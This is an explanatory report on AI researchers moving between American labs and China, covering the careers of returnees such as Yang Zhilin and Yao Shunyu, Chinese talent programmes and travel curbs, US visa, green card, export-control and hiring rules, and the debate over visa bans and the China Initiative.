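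The table leaves out the people who matter most for secrets, those who recently saw unpublished work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or a similar lab and then moved to a Chinese competitor. Nobody has published a full count of them. The headhunters' figure comes closest and suggests dozens a year rather than hundreds, though some of those 30 people may never have worked on anything secret.

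### Three careers

Researchers may take their general skill and any published methods to a new employer, but not unpublished methods, even if they have memorised them. Three well-known returnees had very different amounts of recent inside knowledge.

**Yang Zhilin** finished his first degree at Tsinghua University in 2015, then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He was a lead author of Transformer-XL and XLNet, two 2019 language-model papers written with colleagues at Google. Transformer-XL let a model draw on much longer stretches of text. The method was public, so Yang was free to use it. His company released the Kimi chatbot in 2023, and its main attraction was its ability to handle very long documents.

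Sheehan and Zhuang date Yang's return to 2023, the year he founded Moonshot, although he had already helped to start a company in Beijing as a student. He completed his doctorate three years before ChatGPT came out, so he can hardly have brought home an American lab's methods for building a modern chatbot. Moonshot has since raised more than a billion dollars. If Anthropic is right that the company collected millions of exchanges with Claude, Moonshot still needed to copy despite Yang's American training.

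**Wu Yonghui** was in a position to know far more. He spent about 17 years at Google, rose to vice-president at Google DeepMind and worked on Gemini before joining ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research in its AI division. ByteDance had reportedly emailed nearly everyone named on the Gemini paper to recruit them. He could bring his long experience of running large projects and the methods in his published work, including a 2016 paper on the neural network behind Google Translate, but not Gemini's unpublished training methods.

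ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has become one of the most popular in China. It was already popular when Wu arrived, and ByteDance is rich enough to buy more chips than most Chinese labs, so it is hard to tell how much of Doubao's success is due to him.

**Yao Shunyu** made the most recent move of the three. He studied at Tsinghua and Princeton, and was the lead author of ReAct, a 2022 paper on getting a language model to alternate between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. Many AI agents now work this way. He then joined OpenAI, where he worked on agents, and left for Tencent in 2025. Tencent made him its chief AI scientist. He may use everything in the ReAct paper, and his sense of which kinds of agent are worth building. OpenAI's unreleased designs are off limits. (Another researcher called Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind the same year, which is just the sort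 of coincidence that trips up a database.)

Nobody appears to have accused Wu or Yao of taking confidential files either. That doesn't rule out the use of remembered secrets, which is very hard to detect. But if recent inside knowledge were what a Chinese lab needed most, Tencent and ByteDance should have had an advantage over Moonshot. Yet Moonshot, whose founder had been out of American research the longest of the three, had the leading open-weight model by December 2026. Three careers are weak evidence, though, and Yao had been at Tencent for little more than a year.

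Yao doesn't think Chinese labs lack technique. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, he called them experts at getting the most out of a few chips but said they lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He also thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was gloomier, saying that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute and that Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers.

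This limits what a returnee can do. A researcher who is good at choosing which large experiments to run is less useful to a lab that can run only a few, though each good choice matters more there. Lee told Times Higher Education that her strategic worry would be the tacit knowledge returnees bring, such as how to identify the most useful research questions. Such judgement also stays useful longer than a remembered training setting, which the old lab may replace within months. If she is right, the most valuable thing a researcher takes to China is usually knowledge they are entitled to use there.

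### How Chinese talent programmes work

The Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, is the best known of China's schemes for recruiting experts from abroad. Local governments run their own, including, according to Kwan, the Pujiang programme in Shanghai and the Peacock Plan in Shenzhen. Typically a Chinese university or company nominates a candidate, or an entrepreneur applies with a business plan, and a panel decides whom to support. Successful candidates get some mix of a personal bonus, research money and help with housing. Full-time recruits to the original Thousand Talents Plan could expect a bonus of one million yuan, about $150,000 at the time. Part-time recruits could keep a job abroad and spend a couple of months a year in China.

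The part-time arrangements worry American officials most. A US Senate investigation in 2019 found contracts that gave Chinese institutions rights to members' inventions or required members to keep the terms confidential. A member who also works for an American employer may owe both the rights to the same invention. Joining a programme is not in itself a crime. In 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to investigators about his involvement in the Thousand Talents Plan and of hiding income, but the case involved no stolen secrets. Congress has since barred members of programmes it considers "malign" from federally funded research. Frontier labs pay for most of their own research, so an employee who joins one of these programmes is more likely to break the lab's rules on outside work than the federal ban.

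These programmes can also give people a reason to steal, because they reward applicants for what they promise to bring. Ding evidently understood this when he wrote his application. A careful panel would ask applicants who owns the technology they are offering.

Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied the programmes' branch for young scientists and reported in *Science* in 2023 that it had attracted good researchers but seldom the very best. Those who returned published more than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had larger teams and more funding. A government bonus of a million yuan may be only a few months' pay for a senior engineer at a frontier lab, so an offer from Tencent or ByteDance is likely to matter more.

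#### The K visa

China introduced the K visa on 1 October 2025 for young foreign scientists and engineers. Holders can stay long term and enter several times, and they don't need an employer to sponsor them. Chinese citizens returning home don't need a visa, but the K visa could help Chinese-born researchers who have become US citizens, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality and requires them to have one.

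China has had trouble attracting foreign researchers despite special visas and grants, according to a study described in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. The NeurIPS data are consistent with this, since 41 percent of all the researchers worked in China and about 39 percent both worked there and had taken their first degree there. Nearly all of China's leading AI researchers were therefore graduates of Chinese universities.

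### China's own fear of losing people

Beijing also worries about know-how leaving China. Its travel controls on AI staff seem to have begun at DeepSeek. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies have asked top engineers and researchers to hand over their passports. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* described a wider group, including people at Alibaba, who needed official approval before travelling abroad. China had long imposed such limits on officials and executives of state companies, but applying them to private AI companies was new.

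By late September, Bloomberg reported, the limits also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, and these relatives needed permission even for short trips. 黃 (2026) points out in *怕都跑去美國？* that this wasn't a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted person's family. All of these accounts rest on unnamed sources, and China has published no list of the people affected. By early December, there were no reports that Beijing had relaxed the limits.

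Under separate, published rules, China has been able since 15 September 2026 to stop citizens from leaving if they break its technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit crimes abroad that harm national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. Even if that is true, the unpublished approval system applies to engineers who haven't broken any rule.

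#### Meta and Manus

Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users, made these worries worse. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the start-up that December for $2 billion. If moving to Singapore had put the company beyond the Chinese government's control, other Chinese founders could have sold their teams to American buyers in the same way.

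In April 2026 China blocked the deal on national security grounds, though it had already gone through. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and that by June the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. At the start of September Manus announced that it was independent again under its original founders. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder, but by early December no later report had established who owns the company.

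Manus had relied on other companies' models, including Claude, so Beijing probably cared more about the team and the precedent the sale would set than about any secret model. Beijing got the company back, but Meta's engineers had already had several months to see how Manus worked, and they still had that knowledge after the sale was undone. American labs have the same problem when a researcher leaves for Beijing.

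The travel limits may also work against China's efforts to bring people home. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites Bloomberg on the risk that ambitious engineers could leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. A Chinese researcher in California who is considering a job at DeepSeek now has to ask whether she could come back to visit her friends, or to return to her old job if she didn't like Hangzhou. For someone with a family, that uncertainty could easily outweigh a million yuan.

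## Student visas, work visas and green cards: who may enter, stay and see what

A Chinese researcher in California who worries that Beijing might not let her leave again if she visits China also needs US permission to stay. Suppose she was born in Wuhan, took her first degree in China, and is about to start a doctorate in machine learning at an American university. She hopes to work at a frontier lab afterwards. She will need a student visa, permission to work after she graduates, a work visa and eventually a green card.

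### Getting in as a student

Most foreign doctoral students come on an F-1 visa. An applicant has to persuade a consular officer that she intends to go home after her studies, so saying she wants a job at OpenAI could count against her. The visa only lets her travel to the border and ask to enter. Once admitted, she can stay as long as she maintains her student status, even if the visa in her passport expires.

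Applying for a visa to study machine learning can lead to extra checks. If the consular officer thinks a student's field is sensitive, the consulate can ask Washington for a security review, known as Visas Mantis, in which several agencies look at her record. This can take weeks or months. The officer can refuse anyone who seems likely to break export control laws. In 2018 the State Department also began giving some Chinese graduate students in robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing one-year visas instead of five-year ones. A student who goes home after her one-year visa expires has to go through the checks again before she can return.

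Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, its policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. The government has never published a list of these institutions. Students' accounts of refusals suggest they include seven universities with close ties to the defence industry, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. President Biden left it in place.

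The proclamation covers student and exchange visas but not work visas, so a Beihang graduate who can't get a visa to study in California could, in principle, still come a few years later as an engineer. Because it applies based on where someone studied, it can also bar a student who has never done any military work.

#### The threat to revoke Chinese students' visas

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. He didn't define either group. The party has about 100 million members, so a broad reading of "connections" could have covered a large share of the roughly 270,000 Chinese students in the country.

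Two weeks later Trump said that Chinese students would remain welcome as part of a trade truce with Beijing. In August he talked about admitting 600,000 of them, more than twice the number already in the country. The State Department said that month that it had revoked about 6,000 visas of students from all countries during the year, mostly because the students had overstayed or broken the law. The mass revocation Rubio had announced did not happen that year.

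The State Department can still revoke a visa at almost any time, and courts seldom review its reasons. A student who loses her visa becomes deportable. Even if nobody tries to deport her, she can't go to a conference abroad and expect to get back in.

### From graduation to a lab job

Foreign students who graduate in the United States can work for a year without a work visa under a scheme called Optional Practical Training, and graduates in science and engineering can add two more years. A lab can therefore hire a foreign researcher the summer she finishes her thesis. But according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026), American news organisations have reported that the administration is considering a $100,000 fee for the scheme. The law firm estimates that the fee could raise over $40 billion if all 400,000 graduates paid it,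 but many would surely leave instead.

To stay beyond three years she will probably need an H-1B visa, which is for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific subject. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B workers a year, plus 20,000 who have a master's degree or doctorate from an American university, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so a professor can hire her at any time of year, while a company has to enter a lottery.

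The company pays $215 to register her for the draw in March, according to *H-1B 2027 registration alert*. The chance of being selected has changed a lot from year to year. The law firm Ogletree Deakins calculates that about 29 percent of registrations succeeded for the 2025 fiscal year and about 35 percent for 2026, when the government selected roughly 120,000. It selects more people than there are places because some employers don't follow through. For 2027, employers sent in about 211,600 registrations, 38.5 percent fewer than the year before, according to SHRM, a human resources association. If the government selected 120,000 again, the average chance was about 57 percent.

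She can usually try three times before her student work permission runs out. With a 35 percent chance each year, her chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.65³, or 73 percent. With a 57 percent chance each year, it is 92 percent.

An engineer at a frontier lab should do better than average, because the H-1B lottery now gives better-paid jobs more entries. Duane Morris' *FY 2027 H-1B Lottery* (2026) explains that since February 2026, a job at the lowest of four wage levels has received one entry and a job at the highest has received four. If one entry had a 30 percent chance, four would have about 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴). The levels compare a salary with others in the same occupation and area, and the leading labs pay enough that most of their researchers should reach the top level. A start-up that pays partly in shares can't offer the same odds.

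A researcher with a strong record can avoid the lottery by applying for an O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no annual cap. She would need evidence such as well-known papers, prizes, an unusually high salary or invitations to judge others' work. The visa lasts up to three years at first, and she can extend it a year at a time without limit. The lead author of a widely used paper should qualify fairly easily, but a new graduate with two conference papers might not, even if her lab considers her its best engineering hire in years.

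### The $100,000 fee and its replacement

On 19 September 2025 Trump issued a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions. Filing fees had previously ranged from about $960 to $7,595, according to Ogletree Deakins. A month later the immigration service explained that the payment didn't apply to people already in the country who were changing from one status to another. This exempted most of the people who might otherwise have paid. Employment Law Worldview estimates that about three-quarters of H-1B workers had graduated from American universities, and they had probably changed status without leaving.

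Our researcher would have been one of them if she had gone straight from her doctorate to the lab. If she had returned to Beijing first and the lab had then tried to hire her from there, the lab would have owed $100,000.

Courts disagreed about whether the president could impose the $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, and an appeals court there heard arguments in March 2026. On 8 June Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled against the fee in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). He found that the fee worked as a tax Congress hadn't authorised and that the agencies had skipped the proper rulemaking procedure, according to the National Law Review. On 24 July the appeals court in Boston refused to let the government keep collecting the fee during its appeal. Around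 the start of October a judge in California also struck down the policies behind the fee on procedural grounds, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

Trump renewed the measure anyway in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026), published on 18 September. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that it extends the payment requirement through September 2027. The Massachusetts ruling stops the government from collecting the fee, but WashU, a university in St. Louis, warns its departments that the fee could come back.

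In August the Department of Homeland Security proposed a second fee, of $103,265, this time following the rulemaking procedure. It divided $8.78 billion in costs from across the immigration system by 85,000, the number of capped H-1B places. The department concedes that it has never before moved one programme's costs onto another only because the people in the second could afford them. But it argues that the fee is about 13 percent of what the median H-1B worker earns over six years, which is $798,000 at $133,000 a year.

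The new fee would apply to our researcher even if she never left California, because it covers every petition under the cap. Barnes & Thornburg notes that it wouldn't apply to extensions, changes of employer or universities. The public had until 24 September to comment. If the government adopted the new fee and won its appeals on the first one, hiring someone from abroad would cost an extra $203,265.

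Neither fee has much to do with espionage. Part of the money from the second would fund national security vetting, but an employer would pay the same for a Chinese engineer as for a French one. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford it for a researcher they wanted, while a ten-person start-up would probably look for someone else.

### The wait for a green card

An H-1B worker can normally stay for six years. To stay permanently, she needs a green card, which most researchers get through their work. The first employment category is for people of extraordinary ability, outstanding professors and researchers, and some executives. The second is for people with advanced degrees, and the third is for other skilled workers and graduates. When her employer files the first papers, she receives a priority date, which is her place in the queue. Applicants in the extraordinary ability group can file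 these papers themselves.

Every month the State Department publishes a Visa Bulletin with a cut-off date for each category and country. People with an earlier priority date can receive their cards. NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) has collected the dates for November 2026:

| Category | Born in mainland China | Born in India | Born in most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 August 2023 | 1 February 2023 | No queue |
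| Second | 1 October 2021 | 1 November 2013 | 1 April 2025 |
| Third | 22 January 2022 | 22 January 2014 | 15 June 2024 |

Most dates stayed the same in December, according to The Korea Daily's *Green Card Bulletin* (2026).

In the first category, the people from China reaching the front of the queue had been waiting for more than three years, and in the second for more than five. Someone who joins now may wait much longer, because the cut-off dates advance by less than a year each year. UT Southwestern's *December 2025 Visa Bulletin* (2025) gave China's cut-off in the second category as 1 June 2021. Eleven months later it had advanced by only four months. At that pace, a new applicant would wait about 14 years in the second category and nearly six in the first. These figures are rough because the dates can jump forward, stop or go backwards, but the difference is large enough that a researcher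 who could qualify for the first category would be foolish to settle for the second.

Once the government has approved her employer's green card petition, she can keep extending her H-1B status past six years for as long as the country limit delays her green card. But she can change jobs only if the new company files its own petition for her. A little before she reaches the end of the queue, she can submit her final application, and while it is pending she can get a work permit that isn't tied to one employer. In November 2026 the immigration service let Chinese applicants in the first category submit theirs if their priority date was before 1 July 2024.

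#### Why birthplace counts

The queue is long because people born in any one country may receive at most 7 percent of the family and employment green cards available under Congress's annual limits. That comes to 25,620 cards per country, calculated from the 2 percent limit of 7,320 for dependent territories in a State Department (2026) bulletin. If those cards were split proportionally, about 9,800 would be for employment, and workers' spouses and children count toward that number. People born in China can receive more in years when applicants from other countries leave some unused.

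In 1965 Congress abolished quotas that had favoured immigrants from northern Europe and set equal limits for all countries. It still assigned immigrants to countries by birthplace, so a new citizenship doesn't shorten the wait. Our researcher would stay in the Chinese queue if she became a Canadian citizen, but she could leave it by marrying a man born in France, because the law lets a couple use either spouse's country of birth. People born in Hong Kong or Taiwan aren't in the queue for mainland China.

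Supporters of the per-country limit say that without it, applicants from India and China would take most of the employment-based green cards for years, and everyone else would wait. Opponents find it unfair that China, with 1.4 billion people, has the same limit as Iceland. Neither argument is about security, and the limit delays Chinese engineers for the same reason it delays Indian engineers, though not for as long.

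### What she may see: deemed exports

Export law may limit what an employer can show a Chinese engineer who is waiting for a green card. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive goods and of the technology for making them. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An employer may therefore need the same permission to show a Chinese engineer a chip layout in San Jose as to email it to Shanghai.

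An employer works through the question roughly as follows.

1. It asks whether the information is already public or comes from basic research that the researchers mean to publish. If so, the rules don't apply. This exempts most of what our researcher did for her doctorate, and any model whose weights are free to download.

2. If the information is private, the employer looks for it on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items in great technical detail.

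3. It establishes which country counts. This is the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, not the country of birth. A Chinese-born Canadian citizen is Canadian for this purpose, although she is still Chinese in the green card queue.

4. It checks whether that item needs a licence for that country. China needs one for many items that Canada doesn't.

5. If a licence is necessary, the employer applies to the Commerce Department, keeps the technology away from her, or gives her other work. A release happens only when she actually sees or hears the information, so a locked folder on a shared server is not a violation.

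An employer filing an H-1B or O-1 petition must certify on the form that it has read these rules and state whether the job requires a licence.

#### Which technology the rules cover

Many processor designs and much of the knowledge needed to make chips have been on the list for years, so chip companies often need licences for Chinese engineers. The US rules introduced in October 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips from China are stricter about shipments but expressly exclude deemed exports. A US company needs a licence to send the technology for those chips to a company in China, but its engineers can discuss it with a Chinese colleague in California without one unless the older rules cover it.

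AI models have been much less tightly controlled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the list. Grok 3 was probably well over that limit. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. That left the weights and training methods of language models largely in a catch-all class of items that a company can share with a Chinese employee in the United States without a licence.

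The export rules are strictest about hardware. An H-1B engineer from China might need a licence to work on a processor but not to see the weights of the newest Claude. Anthropic could still choose to deny her access.

#### Why a green card ends the restriction

The licence requirement applies only to a "foreign person", which the regulations define to exclude US citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum. Once a Chinese researcher receives a green card, her employer can show her everything it could show a US-born colleague, even if she is still a Chinese citizen with parents in China.

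The licensing rules exempt permanent residents on the assumption that they have settled in the United States, while temporary workers may well take their knowledge home. That assumption is reasonable for most people, but it does little to guard against the exceptions, since a green card holder such as Linwei Ding needs no licence to read a chip design. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general proposed a tighter test based on country of birth, which would have put a Canadian who left Tehran as a baby under the rules for Iran. Companies and universities objected, and the department abandoned the idea in 2006.

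A green card doesn't give its holder the right to take technology out of the country. If our researcher emailed a controlled design to Beijing, or carried it there on a laptop, that would be an ordinary export. Trade secret law also applies to her as it does to everyone else.

### What an employer may ask, and whom it may refuse

An AI lab worried about spies cannot legally restrict most jobs to American citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act (8 U.S.C. 1324b) forbids employers with four or more staff from rejecting citizens, recent green card holders, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship or immigration status.

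Students and H-1B workers don't have this protection. A lab may ask every applicant whether they are authorised to work in the United States and whether they will need sponsorship now or later, and it may reject everyone who needs sponsorship. But it can't sponsor French and Indian engineers while refusing Chinese ones because of where they come from. A separate law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, prohibits national-origin discrimination whatever visa the person holds, and it also covers treatment at work. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that Title VII allows employers to distinguish by citizenship, unless they use it as a cover for discriminating by national origin. A lab that kept only its Chinese citizens away from model weights would risk a lawsuit over whether it was distinguishing by citizenship or by national origin.

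Most green card holders can apply for citizenship after five years. If they don't apply within six months of becoming eligible, section 1324b no longer protects them from being refused a job over their citizenship status. Many Chinese green card holders hesitate to apply because, as US citizens, they would need a visa to visit their parents in China.

Under export rules, a company hiring for a job that involves controlled technology can ask whether an applicant is a citizen, a green card holder, a refugee or a person with asylum. If she is none of these, it can ask about her citizenship, work out whether it needs a licence, and decide not to hire her if getting one is too much trouble. But export rules never require a company to hire only citizens. Section 1324b makes an exception where a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship, as with jobs that need a security clearance.

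In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had required green card holders to show a foreign passport. The department sued SpaceX the same year for turning away refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX said export law prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in February 2025, after the change of administration, so no court ruled on SpaceX's claim.

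### Three colleagues from China

Suppose three engineers, all Chinese citizens born in China, do the same work on the same team at a California company that designs AI chips. One graduated last year and has student work permission, one has an H-1B visa, and one has had a green card for two years.

| | Recent graduate | H-1B engineer | Green card holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long she can work | Up to three years | Usually six years, longer while in the green card queue | No limit |
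| If she loses her job | Up to 150 days out of work over the three years | Up to 60 days to find a new sponsor | She can stay |
| Returning from a trip abroad | Needs a valid visa, perhaps after new checks | Needs a valid visa, perhaps after new checks | Needs no visa, but a long absence can cost her the card |
| Seeing a controlled chip design | Employer needs a licence | Employer needs a licence | No licence |
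| Can a company reject her over her immigration status? | Yes | Yes | No |

The three know much the same things, so each could do about as much harm by taking that knowledge to a competitor. The rules treat them differently according to how settled they are in the United States. The green card holder can see the most, and her employer doesn't need a Commerce Department license to show it to her, but she has the least reason to leave. The graduate depends on a lottery for her work visa. If a company in Shenzhen offers her a job in the month she loses the lottery for the third time, she may accept even though she never wanted to leave.

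If they worked on training methods at Anthropic instead, the row about licences would probably disappear, and the other differences would remain.

### The refusal of Kai Chen

Some people lose the right to stay in the United States for reasons unrelated to China or secrets. Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had to leave after 12 years in the country when the government refused Chen a green card in April 2025. Noam Brown, a colleague at OpenAI, announced the decision on social media and called Chen one of the best AI researchers he had worked with.

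Nobody suggested that Chen was a security risk. Brown later wrote that the cause might have been a paperwork problem in a filing from about two years earlier. If so, a clerical matter removed someone who knew how OpenAI had built one of its largest models and whom the company badly wanted to keep. One case can't show how often this happens, and an outsider can't tell whether officials were wrong to refuse the application, since it may have had a real defect.

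Chen planned to keep working for OpenAI from Vancouver, which limited the company's loss. OpenAI could hardly have let a Chinese researcher do the same job from Beijing.

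## Do visa restrictions protect AI secrets?

Kai Chen's green card application seems to have failed for reasons unrelated to secrets. Some members of Congress want to keep people out of the United States to protect secrets, starting with students from China.

### The argument for keeping people out

In March 2025 Representative Riley Moore, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the Stop CCP VISAs Act (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). The bill would deny a visa to any Chinese national coming "for the purpose of conducting research or pursuing a course of study" (Adams, *W.Va. Lawmaker Aims to Ban Chinese Nationals From Student Visas*, 2025). Moore argued that student visas have "literally invited the CCP to spy on our military" and steal American intellectual property (Office of Rep. Riley Moore, *Congressman Moore Introduces Stop CCP VISAs Act*, 2025). In a video on the bill, he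 added, "I don’t remember us having 300,000 Soviets studying here during the Cold War" (Office of Rep. Riley Moore, *Rep. Moore's Stop CCP VISAs Act Would Halt Issuance of Student Visas*).

Senator Ashley Moody of Florida, who sponsored the Senate version, put more emphasis on coercion. She said Chinese law forces Chinese citizens to spy, and that "those who refuse face retaliation and persecution against themselves and family members".

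The argument has four steps:

1. Some Chinese nationals at American labs and universities will pass on secrets.
2. The Chinese government can compel them to, by law or through their families.
3. Vetting can't pick out the ones who will.
4. So the United States should admit or employ fewer Chinese nationals.

The conclusion also depends on the secrets protected being worth more than the people lost, an assumption the bill's sponsors don't discuss.

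Some calls for visa bans are not about technology. IANS's *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the State Department to cancel all Chinese nationals' student and exchange visas because of alleged Chinese interference in American elections.

### Some people do pass on secrets

At least one person, Linwei Ding, stole files from Google. The Department of Justice (2020) wrote that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of trade secret theft cases had some connection to China.

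Immigrants in general also make up a large share of known spies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890, or 60 percent, were born abroad, while immigrants never made up more than about 14 percent of the population. But the foreign-born spies averaged about 30 a year, from all countries combined. Cato concluded that the danger didn't justify banning immigration from China, but did justify continuing to exclude suspected spies under existing law.

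Prosecution figures also reflect whom investigators suspect. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a law review study, examined a random sample of 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. It found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. That suggests prosecutors brought weaker cases against them, though it doesn't rule out a higher rate of real offending.

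Some of the numbers in this debate are much weaker. Washington Examiner's *New warning about Chinese student ‘espionage,’ which costs US $600 billion* (2025) covers a report by the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants less immigration. The $600 billion a year matches the top of a range that a private commission on intellectual property published in 2017. That range included counterfeit goods and pirated software, so the figure can't be the cost of spying by students. Former FBI director Christopher Wray said in 2022 that over 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, according to House Homeland Security Committee (2025). Those are investigations, not convictions, and many concern hackers who never needed a visa.

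### Compulsion reaches further than visas

Moody overstates what Chinese law requires. FDD (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, describes a duty to cooperate with intelligence officials during their investigations, which is narrower than a general order to spy. But the difference may matter little to an engineer whose parents live in Wuhan if an official visits the parents.

The Washington Times (2025) describes a man who threatened to cut off a fellow student's hands because she had posted flyers. He also threatened to alert Chinese security services so that they could target her family in China. She was a victim of the kind of pressure Moody describes, and a ban on Chinese students would have kept her out too.

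Pressure through relatives also doesn't stop when someone's immigration status changes. A naturalised American with parents in Wuhan is about as exposed as a student whose parents live there. If family ties justified keeping people away from secrets, the policy would have to cover many US citizens, whom a visa ban doesn't affect.

### Vetting, and what a ban would miss

Supporters of visa restrictions are right that vetting misses people. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began talking to a recruiter in China the following year, so a check when he started would have found little. Screening a whole workforce also flags many innocent people for every spy.

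Lists based on background have the same problem. In early 2026 the AAF, a conservative group, profiled 21 Chinese academics at American universities, chosen for their Communist Party ties, affiliations in China, subjects and funding. The Federalist (2026), which reported the list sympathetically, noted that there was no evidence of espionage or illegal activity in any of the 21 cases. Restrictionists could reply that this is why they want a rule for everyone, but if background is such a poor predictor of who will steal, a rule based only on nationality, which is an even poorer predictor, will mostly keep out people who wouldn't steal anything.

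Moore's bill would also be a poor way to protect AI secrets. It covers students and visiting researchers, who mostly work on things their universities intend to publish. It doesn't cover work visas, so a Tsinghua graduate could still come straight to OpenAI as an engineer. The three cases Moore cites involved photographs of soldiers on exercise, a drone over a naval shipyard, and a man Beijing had told to recruit spies. The last case involved advanced technology, but none involved an AI lab.

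Most Chinese researchers at American labs first came to the United States to study, so supporters can argue that the ban would reduce the number who later join the labs. But it would work slowly, because it would not affect people who already work there. In ten years, its main effect would be a shortage of the kind of researchers the labs now hire.

The comparison with the Soviet Union supports Moore's argument less than it seems to. A few Soviet students did come to the United States, and one of them, Oleg Kalugin, was a KGB officer. But a rule against Soviet nationals wouldn't have kept out the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who was German.

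Some conservatives oppose the bill on security grounds. The Federalist's *Ending All Visas For Chinese Students Could Send Them Into The Arms* (2025) argues that the bill could do more damage to national security than it prevents. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), which represents many of the scholars affected, warned that the bill would harm the supply of talent.

### The China Initiative

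The United States has already tried a campaign aimed at one country, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to find and prosecute economic espionage. By late 2021, MIT Technology Review had identified 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and many of those charges were for ordinary theft of trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. That figure is low partly because some defendants, including hackers, were in China, where American police couldn't arrest them, and because some cases were still open.

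Many of the remaining cases were against academics accused of hiding links to Chinese institutions from their universities or funding agencies. Rowe, a law professor at the University of Virginia, studied the prosecutions of professors and found that none was charged with economic espionage, although people called them spies. She also writes that almost all were convicted of some crime. This is hard to reconcile with the cases that collapsed, including those against Gang Chen at MIT and Qing Wang at the Cleveland Clinic, so the conviction rate must depend on which cases are counted.

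#### The acquittal of Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was one of the accused. The FBI began investigating him in 2018 on suspicion of economic espionage and secret membership of the Thousand Talents Plan (Thomas, 2021, *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*). Both suspicions proved unfounded, but the agents kept looking and found that he had a part-time job at the Beijing University of Technology, which he hadn't listed on his university's disclosure forms.

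Congress forbids NASA to spend money on collaboration with China. Prosecutors therefore argued that Hu had defrauded NASA, which funded some of his work, by hiding the job. Under his contracts, he was paid about $4,700 a month and expected to work at least two months a year, for a minimum of about $9,400. The university's form gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what to disclose. Hu had also told his contacts at a NASA laboratory about his Chinese collaborations, and staff there and at the university had removed the collaborations from his application.

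The jury couldn't agree on a verdict in June 2021. In September, Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on all charges because prosecutors hadn't shown that he knowingly broke the rules or meant to deceive NASA. By then Hu, a Canadian citizen, had lost his permission to work in the United States because of the case, and the university had fired him. It later rehired him.

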